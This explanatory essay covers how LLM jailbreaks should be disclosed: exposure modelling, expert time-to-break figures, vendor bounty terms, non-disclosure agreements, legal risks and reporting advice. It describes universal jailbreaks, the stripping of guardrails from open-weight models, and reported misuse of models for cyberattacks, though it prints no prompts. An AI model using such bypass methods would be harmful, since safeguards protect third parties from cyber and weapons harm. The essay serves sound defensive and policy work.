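In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Its critics also drew on software security, arguing that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the actual model. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that holding it back was futile.

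*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) asks whether these borrowed arguments fit AI research. Publication helps attackers only if they can understand and apply the knowledge and would not have got it some other way. It most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. The same two factors limit how much defenders gain. Their gain also depends on how many more people start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

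Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because if every researcher reasoned that way, everyone would publish. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

Software does well on these factors. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the vulnerability completely and spreads automatically. Locks do badly on them. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used in large buildings. The weakness had no simple remedy short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, much as some had objected to Hobbs's contests.

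Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble the locks more than the software, because its misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People have good reasons to trust a familiar voice, and a software patch can't change that. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it widely might mean monitoring ordinary calls. Defenders may also learn little from publication. Those with many AI researchers, such as Facebook, would probably have made the discovery themselves. The paper tentatively concludes that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software. It doesn't consider the other benefits of open science, which could still outweigh the harm.

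This account only partly fits jailbreaks. GPT-2 was the tool that people might misuse, and the weak point was the public's trust in text. A jailbreak is more like a software vulnerability because it exploits a defect in a product that a company maintains. How close the resemblance is depends on whether the company can repair the defect, how soon attackers would find it, how much skill it takes to exploit, and who gets hurt.

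### Whether a repair exists

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google, by contrast, doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right answer for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

Recent results partly support both sides. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers provide further protection, and Astra's system card says that OpenAI also retests the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and an attacker needs only one method that still works.

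Fixing one jailbreak also leaves the general problem unsolved. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a decade of research made slow progress even on toy problems, such as defending against tiny changes to a model's input, and argues that the situation is worse for large language models. Xander Davies leads the team at Britain's AI Security Institute that attacks companies' safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he reports that his team has broken every model it has tried to test, and that it developed more sophisticated attacks whenever the defenders improved.

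A vendor may sometimes prefer not to fix a weakness. In May 2026 The Indian Express reported that the security firm LayerX had told Anthropic weeks earlier about a simple way to make Claude attack a computer network, and the loophole was still open. Closing it might have stopped companies from testing their own defences, as well as stopping criminals.

The exposure model for software assumed a complete repair. The table applies that model to a full year with either no repair or a repair on day 14 that stops 90% of attacks. After that repair, each day on which attackers know the method counts as a tenth of a day of exposure.

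| Daily chance that attackers find it | No repair, kept secret | No repair, published at once | 90% repair, details kept secret | 90% repair, details published on day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 59 | 365 | 6 | 35 |
| 1% | 268 | 365 | 28 | 36 |
| 5% | 345 | 365 | 38 | 39 |

If a weakness will never be fixed, publishing it can't shorten the exposure, and reporting it privately to the vendor is no better than staying silent. Secrecy still delays attackers, but on average by at most 100 days if they have a 1% chance of finding the weakness each day, and 20 days if they have a 5% chance. Only a benefit the model leaves out, such as warning people who can protect themselves, could then justify publication.

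When a repair is only partial, following the usual advice to publish once the vendor has finished can increase exposure. If attackers would rarely find the weakness themselves, publishing the details on the day of the repair raises exposure from about 6 days to 35. If they would find it within weeks, publishing adds about a day. A finder should therefore ask the vendor whether it has made a repair and how much of the weakness remains.

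Hosted models are easier to protect than ordinary software in one respect. When a vendor changes a filter on its own servers, the change can reach every user at once. No large group of machines stays unpatched, like those attacked by the worms Culp described, and attackers can't compare the old code with the new. Neither advantage applies to open-weight models.

### How soon attackers would find it

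No study has measured how often jailbreaks are rediscovered, as two studies have for software flaws. The best available evidence is how long experts take to break a filter. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of harmful request. When the UK government announced the report, it said that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

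The latest figure is for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on vulnerability disclosure, reports that the institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request they tested, including in longer tasks where the model acts on its own. OpenAI had supplied the requests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

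| What the institute's team attacked | Expert time | Account |
|---|---|---|
| A model, using an attack that was already public | about 10 minutes | Davies |
| A model released six months later | over 7 hours | Davies |
| One model, for a narrow set of biological requests | about 5 hours | Davies |
| The same model, for other harmful requests | about 10 minutes | Davies |
| Current models from different companies | 30 minutes to 5 hours | Davies |
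| GPT-5.5, for cyber requests | 6 hours | *Policy Pulse* |

Davies attributes the improvement mainly to targeted work by the companies, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break. That would explain why the same model's safeguards can take hours to break for biological requests but only minutes for others. He calls hours a rough measure, and he gave his figures in a talk before the GPT-5.5 test.

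The institute's team broke the filter in six hours, which suggests that other people could soon do the same. But most attackers have less practice than this professional team, and they risk losing their accounts if the company notices. Some filters hold out much longer, and Fable 5's withstood over 1,000 hours of outside testing before launch. However, the AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 that it could automatically generate universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. Attackers with similar tools would need fewer expert hours.

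These times also measure how quickly someone finds any jailbreak, not how quickly a second person finds the same one. Research by Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. The AI Security Institute found dozens of weaknesses in its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic. If a filter has 100 equally obscure jailbreaks and attackers find one every ten days on average, the chance that they find any particular one is only about 0.1% a day.

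Attackers who already have another jailbreak that works equally well lose little if this one stays secret or if the vendor repairs only this one. The exposure calculation should therefore use the chance that attackers find any jailbreak giving the same help. Using the low chance that they find this particular one makes secrecy seem too valuable in the table. When the chance of finding any such jailbreak is high, a finder can do more good by showing the vendor what many jailbreaks have in common than by guarding or reporting one prompt.

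### How little skill a published jailbreak demands

Exploiting a published software vulnerability often requires writing a program. A jailbreak may be just text that anyone can copy, in which case Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone includes almost everyone with an account. Other jailbreaks need patient steering by an expert, so publishing them without a tool helps fewer people.

An attacker also has to be able to use the answer. Laboratory instructions are little use to someone without materials or practice, although models increasingly help with the practice. The AI Security Institute reports that some models are up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. In cyberattacks, the model may do much of the work itself, so someone with a copied prompt could get it to plan the attack and carry out much of it.

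In the exposure model, a low skill requirement raises the number of attackers on each day after publication. Without a repair, and with a 1% daily chance of discovery, publishing at once gives 365 days of exposure in a year, compared with an average of 268 if the weakness is withheld. If publishing also attracts five times as many attackers, total harm is nearly seven times as high. For software, a fast repair could partly offset such an increase.

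Open-weight models are different again. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told The Indian Express that removing a model's guardrails was very complicated a year earlier but people could now do it from a phone. If that is right, keeping a jailbreak of an open-weight model secret protects almost nobody, because attackers can remove the filter altogether. A public warning could still help a company about to build a product on the model that wrongly assumes its filter works.

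### Who gets hurt

A publicly known flaw in a web browser mostly endangers the browser's users, who can install the patch or switch to another browser. A jailbreak that helps with a cyberattack or a weapon can endanger people who have never used the model. *Policy Pulse* describes the GPT-5.5 finding as affecting hundreds of millions of people who use products built on OpenAI's models. Those products may well share the weakness, but an attacker can choose victims who use none of them.

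This weakens one of the main benefits of disclosure, because a hospital can't patch somebody else's chatbot. It can improve its general defences, but it would hardly need the working prompt for that. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar objection to the slogan that users should decide for themselves, because being able to decide does little for people whose problem has no good solution.

Vendors also have less motive to fix a jailbreak when the people it harms are not their customers. Customers harmed by a software vendor's slow patches can complain or leave, but outsiders harmed by a jailbreak have no business to take elsewhere, so the pressure has to come from governments, the press or the courts. Publicity may therefore be more useful for putting pressure on the vendor, even though it is less useful as a warning.

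When the users are the ones at risk, such as when a filter misses encouragement of self-harm, parents can keep their children off the product and companies can add their own checks. To do this, they need to know about the failure soon, even if no repair is coming, but they don't need the prompt that demonstrates it.

### The case for publishing

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many people who find jailbreaks post them on X, partly because the official programmes would require lasting confidentiality. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, made a general argument for publishing in 2019, when his team released a text model immediately. He accepted that such models were dangerous but thought researchers needed access to them to guard against misuse.

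The best argument for publication is that attackers may already know about the weakness. The Indian Express reports that some people who discover a jailbreak keep it secret so that the company won't fix it before they have used it. Publishing the jailbreak ends their advantage if the company can then fix it. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A government's hackers may not need the publication, but many less skilled people would learn something new from it.

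Publicity may also make companies act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is closed and confidential, with its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which is open to anyone and allows coordinated publication. They attribute the difference to outside pressure after the US government's intervention over Fable 5, because cyberattacks do not seem to pose a greater risk. This is one company's response to one unusual event, and the pressure came from a government rather than from a public prompt. The case supports making the existence of a weakness known, but it is little help in deciding whether to publish the means of exploiting it.

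### The case for withholding

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think publishing a powerful jailbreak before the developer has patched it is unsafe, because people could use it to extract dangerous information. Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusions also support caution whenever a repair is doubtful.

The case becomes stronger as models improve. A software exploit usually becomes less useful as people update the program, but a published jailbreak can become more useful if the next model shares the weakness, because the same prompt then works on a more capable system. OpenAI's retests are meant to prevent this, but they can cover only the company's own models and the methods it knows about.

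This argument can lead people to overlook the drawbacks of secrecy. Bostrom notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and a developer has an interest in keeping its failures quiet. The danger of misuse can justify keeping a prompt from the public, but not from the vendor that could repair the filter.

### Publishing the class but not the input

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, while letting researchers describe their work at a high level after a repair or an agreed period. Buyers and regulators would then learn that the filter had failed, and the vendor would still face some embarrassment, but few readers could misuse the account without further work.

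Journalists also choose what to publish and what to withhold. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, describes how Davies's team extracted a recipe for a lethal mixture from an AI system that the newspaper agreed not to name. Withholding the name protects the system while it remains vulnerable, but its customers can't tell that the story concerns them.

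Without the prompt, outsiders also can't check the success rate, and a vendor can dismiss the finding as theoretical, as Intel did with Ferguson's. Giving an independent tester confidential access would solve much of this problem, but the idea hazard would remain, since a description of the class may be enough for a skilled attacker.

### Rando's case against the marginal paper

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Javier Rando, who researches adversarial problems, questions whether many jailbreak papers should exist. Rando compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which teams competed for small improvements. Researchers who already know that a model is vulnerable to some method vary the method and report a success rate five percentage points higher, which adds nothing to what is known about why the filter fails.

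Rando contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. After a famous early article on exploiting these errors, the important work found fundamentally new ways to exploit them, or ways to defend against them. Researchers did not write hundreds of papers that each added one more example. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* therefore advises researchers to avoid new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason.

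His argument is about scientific value, and he does not claim that the marginal papers are especially dangerous. But it matters for disclosure, because publishing a paper that barely helps defenders isn't justified if it helps attackers even a little. Bostrom, too, lists investing less in certain discoveries as an alternative to suppressing them afterwards.

Some of Rando's colleagues replied that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that could lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but would rather see newcomers work on more promising problems. The vendor may still need to know about a small variation that gets past a repaired filter, even if it has no scientific value. In that case, the finder can report it privately instead of writing a paper.

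### "Other jailbreaks already exist"

Researchers who publish jailbreaks often argue that one more adds little risk. In the ethics section of *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) say that their jailbreaks are no more powerful than the many jailbreaks, uncensored models and other ways to remove safety measures that already exist. They think it essential to solve these weaknesses now, while language models on their own are "not yet sufficiently capable" of carrying out harmful instructions in extremely harmful ways. They also give defenders a protective layer that cut the success rate of their strongest attacks on GPT-4o from 44% to 6%.

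The first premise has become less reliable. Attackers still have plenty of other methods for weakly defended subjects and open-weight models. For the best-defended requests, Davies's figures suggest that public attacks stopped working quickly from one model generation to the next, so a new method could help attackers a great deal. Uncensored models are also an imperfect substitute, because a jailbroken frontier model can give attackers abilities that downloadable models don't yet have. *Policy Pulse* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, about eight months behind closed frontier models in cyber skills.

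Shevlane and Dafoe would object even if plenty of alternatives existed, because a hundred papers that each add little to earlier work may together add a lot.

The premise about capability was reasonable for the models that Broomfield and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it no longer holds for cyberattacks. In the institute's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks. It also completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company's network in 2 of 10 attempts. The institute estimates that the intrusion would take a human expert about 20 hours. Digital Watch notes that the simulations had no active defenders, and that no model had completed a separate simulation of an industrial control system. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has become the first OpenAI model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability, according to Futurum Group's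 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

Evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic found Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks. None of this evidence proves that a particular published jailbreak would cause a disaster, and the evidence on biological weapons is less direct. But researchers publishing in late 2026 can't assume that models are too weak to do serious harm.

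Leaving out the code also protects less than it once did. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can automatically turn published descriptions of jailbreaks into working tests, in some cases from the paper's text alone. Vendors can use this to check their filters sooner, but attackers with similar tools would need less skill to use a paper. Withholding the prompt may therefore offer very little protection if the researcher explains the method in full.

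## Where to report a weakness, and on what terms

Someone who finds a jailbreak and keeps it from the public still has to report it to somebody who can repair the filter. Ordinary software vendors often publish a contact address and rules for reporting weaknesses. Many AI companies have no such address, and few of the rest say they want to hear about jailbreaks.

### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. They chose the companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner, because many firms advertise AI they barely use. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on the main bug-bounty platforms, through search engines, in the contact files that some websites publish for security researchers, and on the company's site.

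The researchers found no reporting channel for 96 companies, or 36%. Some of these may have one, but a finder would probably have as much trouble locating it as the researchers did. About 40% of the companies paid for reports, 16% accepted them without paying, and 8% gave little more than an email address.

Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI weaknesses. Companies that build models did best, with about half mentioning them and only 8% lacking a channel, whereas 68% of data-science platforms had none. The 48 policies differ sharply in what they accept:

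| Type of weakness | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hiding instructions in what a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

The survey's 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks is based on only 11 mentions, with three vendors explicitly accepting them. Vendors are much more willing to accept weaknesses that expose data or the vendor's own model. Some that otherwise exclude jailbreaks and injected prompts accept them when they have a further effect, such as changing a victim's account. A finder whose jailbreak has such an effect should therefore describe it first in the report.

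In the policies Piao and colleagues reviewed, eight vendors justified their exclusions by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said such failures were hard to reproduce. Reporting the success rate over repeated runs would answer the objection about reproducibility, and comparing the model's output with ordinary search results would help to show impact.

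The largest group, 115 companies, had a reporting channel but no rules on AI weaknesses, which doesn't mean they would refuse a report about one. The company behind the code editor Cursor didn't mention AI weaknesses in its policy, but it fixed a flaw that let an injected prompt run code on a user's machine. The platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd also let finders file a report under an AI category even if the vendor has never said whether it accepts such reports.

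The failures that reach the news are often the kinds that vendors exclude. Of 319 incidents involving companies in the survey, 26% concerned discrimination or toxic content and 15% misinformation. The incidents come from a public database that relies heavily on press reports, and the press probably covers an offensive chatbot more readily than a data leak that was quietly fixed.

Policies were changing quickly when the survey ended in August 2025. At least twenty companies had revised their AI rules in 2024, and more than fifteen had done so in 2025. The paper, accepted for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, and a poster by Piao, Li and Woods (2026) use the same data, so neither shows how far the gap has closed since the survey ended.

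### The developers' own terms

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic and OpenAI are the only large developers with programmes that invite jailbreaks. The terms depend heavily on the subject of the jailbreak. The table compares the two closed biology programmes with Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks and its general bug bounty.

| | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, cyber | Anthropic, general |
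|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | March 2026 | April 2026, updated for GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | May 2026 |
| Scope | Universal jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Infrastructure and code; jailbreaks only by email |
| Who may submit | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone | Anyone not under US sanctions |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 | $50,000, less for partial success | None | Bounties, but not for jailbreaks |
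| Confidentiality | Agreement covers even repaired jailbreaks | Agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and messages | No agreement | Silence until Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Publication | Only with consent | Only with consent | After agreeing the timing | After agreeing the timing |
| Telling other vendors | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed for similar weaknesses in their services |

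These terms change often. OpenAI doubled its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 when it added GPT-5.6, and closed testing of GPT-5.5 on 27 July. Both companies have since released newer models, so someone whose jailbreak works only on GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1 should ask whether the programme covers that model before relying on the terms.

The biology programmes reward a narrow kind of finding. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with its current classifiers, then pays on a sliding scale for a method that gets detailed answers across the set. Under OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the full reward went to the first person whose single prompt drew answers to all five questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. A report that a filter misses a third of harmful requests in Hausa would probably not qualify for the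 main prize in either programme, although that weakness could endanger more people than an elaborate universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes may not cover chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but in its terms Anthropic asks specifically for information about biological threats, and OpenAI's five questions concerned biosafety. Anyone who finds a chemical weapons jailbreak should ask whether it qualifies before signing anything.

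For cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic has published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. Ransomware and sabotage of power systems are prohibited. Developing exploits is "high-risk dual use", which Anthropic also intends to block until it can limit access to known professionals. Public network scanning is low-risk, and analysing logs is benign. Getting a scanning request through is therefore a much weaker finding than getting ransomware through. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic set up the programme after the US government intervened over Fable 5.

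Anthropic's general bug bounty excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. Anthropic tells finders not to reveal a vulnerability to any third party without its written permission, but says they are free to report similar vulnerabilities in other organisations' services. These terms are confusing. On the most natural reading, a finder may tell OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra has a weakness, but needs Anthropic's written permission to add that Claude has it too.

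OpenAI's public bug bounties have become slightly more open to jailbreaks. Its earlier rules, posted on Bugcrowd, excluded them because model safety issues were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Its current public Safety Bug Bounty still excludes general jailbreaks, but OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. Rude language and information that a search engine would easily find do not qualify. A finder who can suggest a specific fix therefore has a better chance of getting a jailbreak into the public programme. For other cases, OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*.

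### Google's exclusion and an unanswered email

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google says that fixes take long-term work. In the policy that Piao and colleagues examined, it also said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be infeasible.

The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is reasonable when someone coaxes a chatbot into swearing, but not when the answer helps that user attack a hospital. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim that no complete repair exists. Even if Google is right, that is mainly a reason not to pay a bounty for each jailbreak, and its engineers could still use the reports to decide what to work on.

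Google directs reports of abuse to separate channels, and users can flag an answer inside the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the in-product tools. They could click "thumbs-down" and label an answer as unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and could not track the report. On a second form, Google asked why the content was illegal in the user's country and warned that it might take no action. Both tools cover a single answer and have no place to describe the method that produced it, which an engineer would need to fix a systematic weakness.

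SpaceXAI asks people to report model issues to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper says he used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He says he attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is his own account of one report, and a company can fix a weakness without replying to the person who reported it. But without a reply, that person can't tell whether the weakness has been fixed, which they need to know before deciding whether to warn anyone else.

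### Signing a non-disclosure agreement

Participants in Anthropic's biology programme may tell people that it exists and that they are in it. They need permission to disclose almost anything else, including a jailbreak that Anthropic has already fixed.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. The test questions concern biological threats, and leaking them would help attackers and spoil the test for later participants. A signed agreement also gives the company a legal remedy against someone who publishes a working jailbreak, which a request to wait does not. Secrecy can still be necessary after a repair if the repair is only partial and attackers would rarely find the method themselves.

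But these arguments apply only to the test questions and the details of the method, while the agreements also cover the fact that the filter failed. A participant can't tell a regulator or a hospital buying the product that a universal jailbreak existed last spring, even without giving details that would help an attacker. Anthropic's agreement is also one-sided, because it lets the company indefinitely use, share or publish whatever participants submit, for its safety research and related purposes.

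The effect on other vendors is harder to justify. Suppose a jailbreak works on three companies' models and the finder submits it to one of the closed programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether the finder may then warn the other two. By contrast, Anthropic asks finders in its general disclosure policy to send a separate report to every affected organisation. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* also argues that developers need a process for disclosing significant risks to each other.

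The first vendor could pass the warning on to other vendors itself. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. But the finder has no way to check that a warning went out, and vendors outside the agreement may not be warned. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

Strict agreements may cause some of the leaks they are meant to prevent, since many finders post their jailbreaks on X instead of signing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and asks why anyone would sign such an agreement for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI launched its GPT-5.5 programme, commenters on Hacker News complained that a participant whose submission OpenAI rejected would have no recourse and would still have to keep quiet.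 These comments don't show how many skilled testers stay away, but the company gets fewer reports when they do.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping only prompts and harmful answers confidential, which would let finders also notify governments and other affected vendors. This seems better than the present terms because it gives up little protection against copying the method. However, each extra recipient adds a chance of a leak, and a small vendor may store reports carelessly. An agreement could address these risks by naming the bodies the finder may tell and the contact to use at each.

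### What the NCSC and the AI Security Institute advised

*From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post by the NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI) that AISI published in September 2025, considers how far ordinary disclosure practice could work for safety filters. It proposes principles for two kinds of scheme, called Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. Professional Security reports that the two organisations drew partly on AISI's experience of judging a public contest to break AI agents.

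Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the principles. A developer should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. It should review its own filter and deal with the first weaknesses before inviting outsiders, who would otherwise spend their time reporting what it already knows. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each a unique identifier and letting testers copy and share an exchange.

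By these standards, the closed biology programmes have a clear scope, since participants know which questions a jailbreak must get the model to answer. A thumbs-down button is a poor way to track reports. An email address alone can meet the tracking standard only if someone replies and gives the finder a reference number.

The two agencies also warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that a developer needs sound basic security first. They cautioned that having a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They left these questions open:

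- what else to borrow from cybersecurity
- which incentives to offer participants
- how to mitigate the weaknesses that people report
- how organisations could cooperate on attacks that work across several models
- how to judge severity without knowing where customers have deployed the model
- how open such programmes should be

Developers have made the most progress on rating severity, through the CJS scale and the Frontier Model Forum's framework, though neither adjusts for the setting in which a customer uses the model. On openness, Anthropic now runs both a closed programme and an open one. Comparing them could be useful if Anthropic published the number of valid reports, the time to repair and the number of leaks for each. Their subjects differ, so the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of confidentiality, but nobody has better evidence on whether a confidentiality agreement leads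 people to report more jailbreaks or fewer.

### The reporter's legal exposure

Testing a safety filter usually means asking for something the vendor's usage policy forbids, so the finder has often broken the terms of use before reporting the weakness. The most likely penalty is a suspended account, which can be serious for a researcher whose other work depends on it.

Computer-misuse laws carry heavier penalties but are less likely to apply. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 both make unauthorised access to a computer a crime. Typing prompts into one's own account doesn't look much like a break-in, and in 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that people who are allowed to obtain information don't exceed their authorised access merely because they use it for an improper purpose. The risk is greater for a tester who opens a new account to get round a ban,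 or who gets a model with access to other systems to read somebody else's files.

Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it was written for security flaws, so testing whether a model gives harmful answers may fall outside it. In Britain, Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act without a specific defence for good-faith research.

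Another American law forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Niels Ferguson withheld his findings about Intel's video protection because of this kind of law. The US authorities have since exempted some good-faith security research on software. In 2024 they declined to add an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI, largely because the obstacles researchers described, such as suspended accounts, came from the companies' control of their platforms and not from this law. The decision leaves researchers unsure about the law, but it suggests that a vendor's own rules are the more immediate problem.

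A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from penalties for testing. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the others. Even a policy with a safe harbour may not protect someone who tests a filter. Anthropic promises in its general bug bounty not to take legal action over research that follows the policy, but jailbreaks are outside that programme's scope, so it is unclear whether someone who reports one by email gets the same protection. Anthropic alone decides whether the researcher acted in good faith. The promise covers legal action by Anthropic but doesn't address account closure, and it can't bind a prosecutor or a cloud company that hosts the model.

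Some policies are too vague for a careful finder to know how to comply. Only about a third of the policies without AI rules mention legal compliance, and three quarters of those tell researchers to obey applicable laws without naming any. A finder can reduce the uncertainty by asking the vendor for written permission that specifies the model, accounts, dates and kinds of request. This permission wouldn't cover content that is illegal to possess.

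### Why a vendor might prefer not to know

Vendors also have legal worries. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits could deter a developer from documenting its models' risks, because the record might later help a plaintiff prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that a company may have a reason not to acknowledge a jailbreak report. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of a bill limiting liability for mass harm from frontier AI, though it later withdrew its support.

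The testimony shows liability matters to at least one developer. It doesn't show that any developer has ignored a report for that reason, and understaffing would explain an unanswered email just as well. Ignoring reports is also a poor legal strategy if the finder keeps a copy, because a dated warning the company never opened could look worse in court than one that led it to investigate and fix the weakness. Companies would have even less reason to ignore reports if the law gave them credit for handling them promptly.

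### What the rules of 2025 and 2026 require

The clearest requirement for a reporting channel is in EN 304 223, a technical standard that the European standards body ETSI published in late 2025. Woolslayer (2026), in *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, explains that organisations that develop or operate AI systems must publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy to comply with it. Developers must also issue security updates where possible, notify the operators of affected systems, and plan for weaknesses they can't easily repair. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells disclosure programmes and so benefits from such a requirement.

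The standard is not law, but Woolslayer expects it to influence regulators, auditors and public buyers as European countries adopt it by late 2026. It closely follows a voluntary British code of practice from January 2025. A vendor could apparently meet the requirement for a policy and still exclude jailbreaks, provided it explained the exclusion clearly.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has legally required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack and to report serious incidents to the authorities. A voluntary code that accompanies the act goes further on safe harbour. Its signatories commit not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet conditions such as following the company's disclosure procedure, but a hobbyist who finds a jailbreak by chance may not count as an evaluator.

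US federal law imposes no general duty on AI companies to accept reports of jailbreaks. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and provides a way for members of the public to report them too. Most of the incidents it defines involve actual harm, so a jailbreak that nobody has misused yet would probably not qualify. So far, European and American lawmakers have written more rules requiring companies to report to governments than rules requiring them to respond to people who report weaknesses.

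### Choosing a channel

A report should go to whoever can repair the weakness. If the weakness appears only in one company's product, the report should go to that company. If it also appears when the finder uses the underlying model directly, the report should go to the model's developer. If it affects several developers' models, the finder should report it to each developer separately or use a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which can be reached directly or through the FLARE-AI form.

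The finder should read the current terms and keep a dated copy before testing further or signing anything. Anthropic, for example, applies the policy in force when the finder disclosed the vulnerability, even if it changes the policy later. Someone who already has a jailbreak should ask the company whether a non-disclosure agreement would cover it, and whether they could still tell other vendors and a government body. If the company won't answer in writing, it is safer to assume that the agreement forbids telling either.

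For a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic's open programme is the obvious choice because the finder keeps the right to publish and to warn others. The choice is harder for a universal biology jailbreak, where a finder who wants to be paid and is willing to keep the finding confidential may prefer a closed programme. Anyone else can email Anthropic or ask OpenAI whether the case fits its public safety programme. Google's abuse-reporting channel is a better first attempt than the button under an answer because a finder needs room to describe the method.

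The first message should give the model and version, the class of request, the success rate and the date of the tests, so that a specialist can see that the finding is serious. It should leave out the working prompt and the model's most harmful answers, because the finder doesn't yet know who reads the inbox. The finder can ask for a secure way to send those, and propose a date for publishing a general account. The message should not ask for payment in return for silence. Anthropic withdraws its safe harbour from anyone who does that, and a prosecutor might call it extortion.

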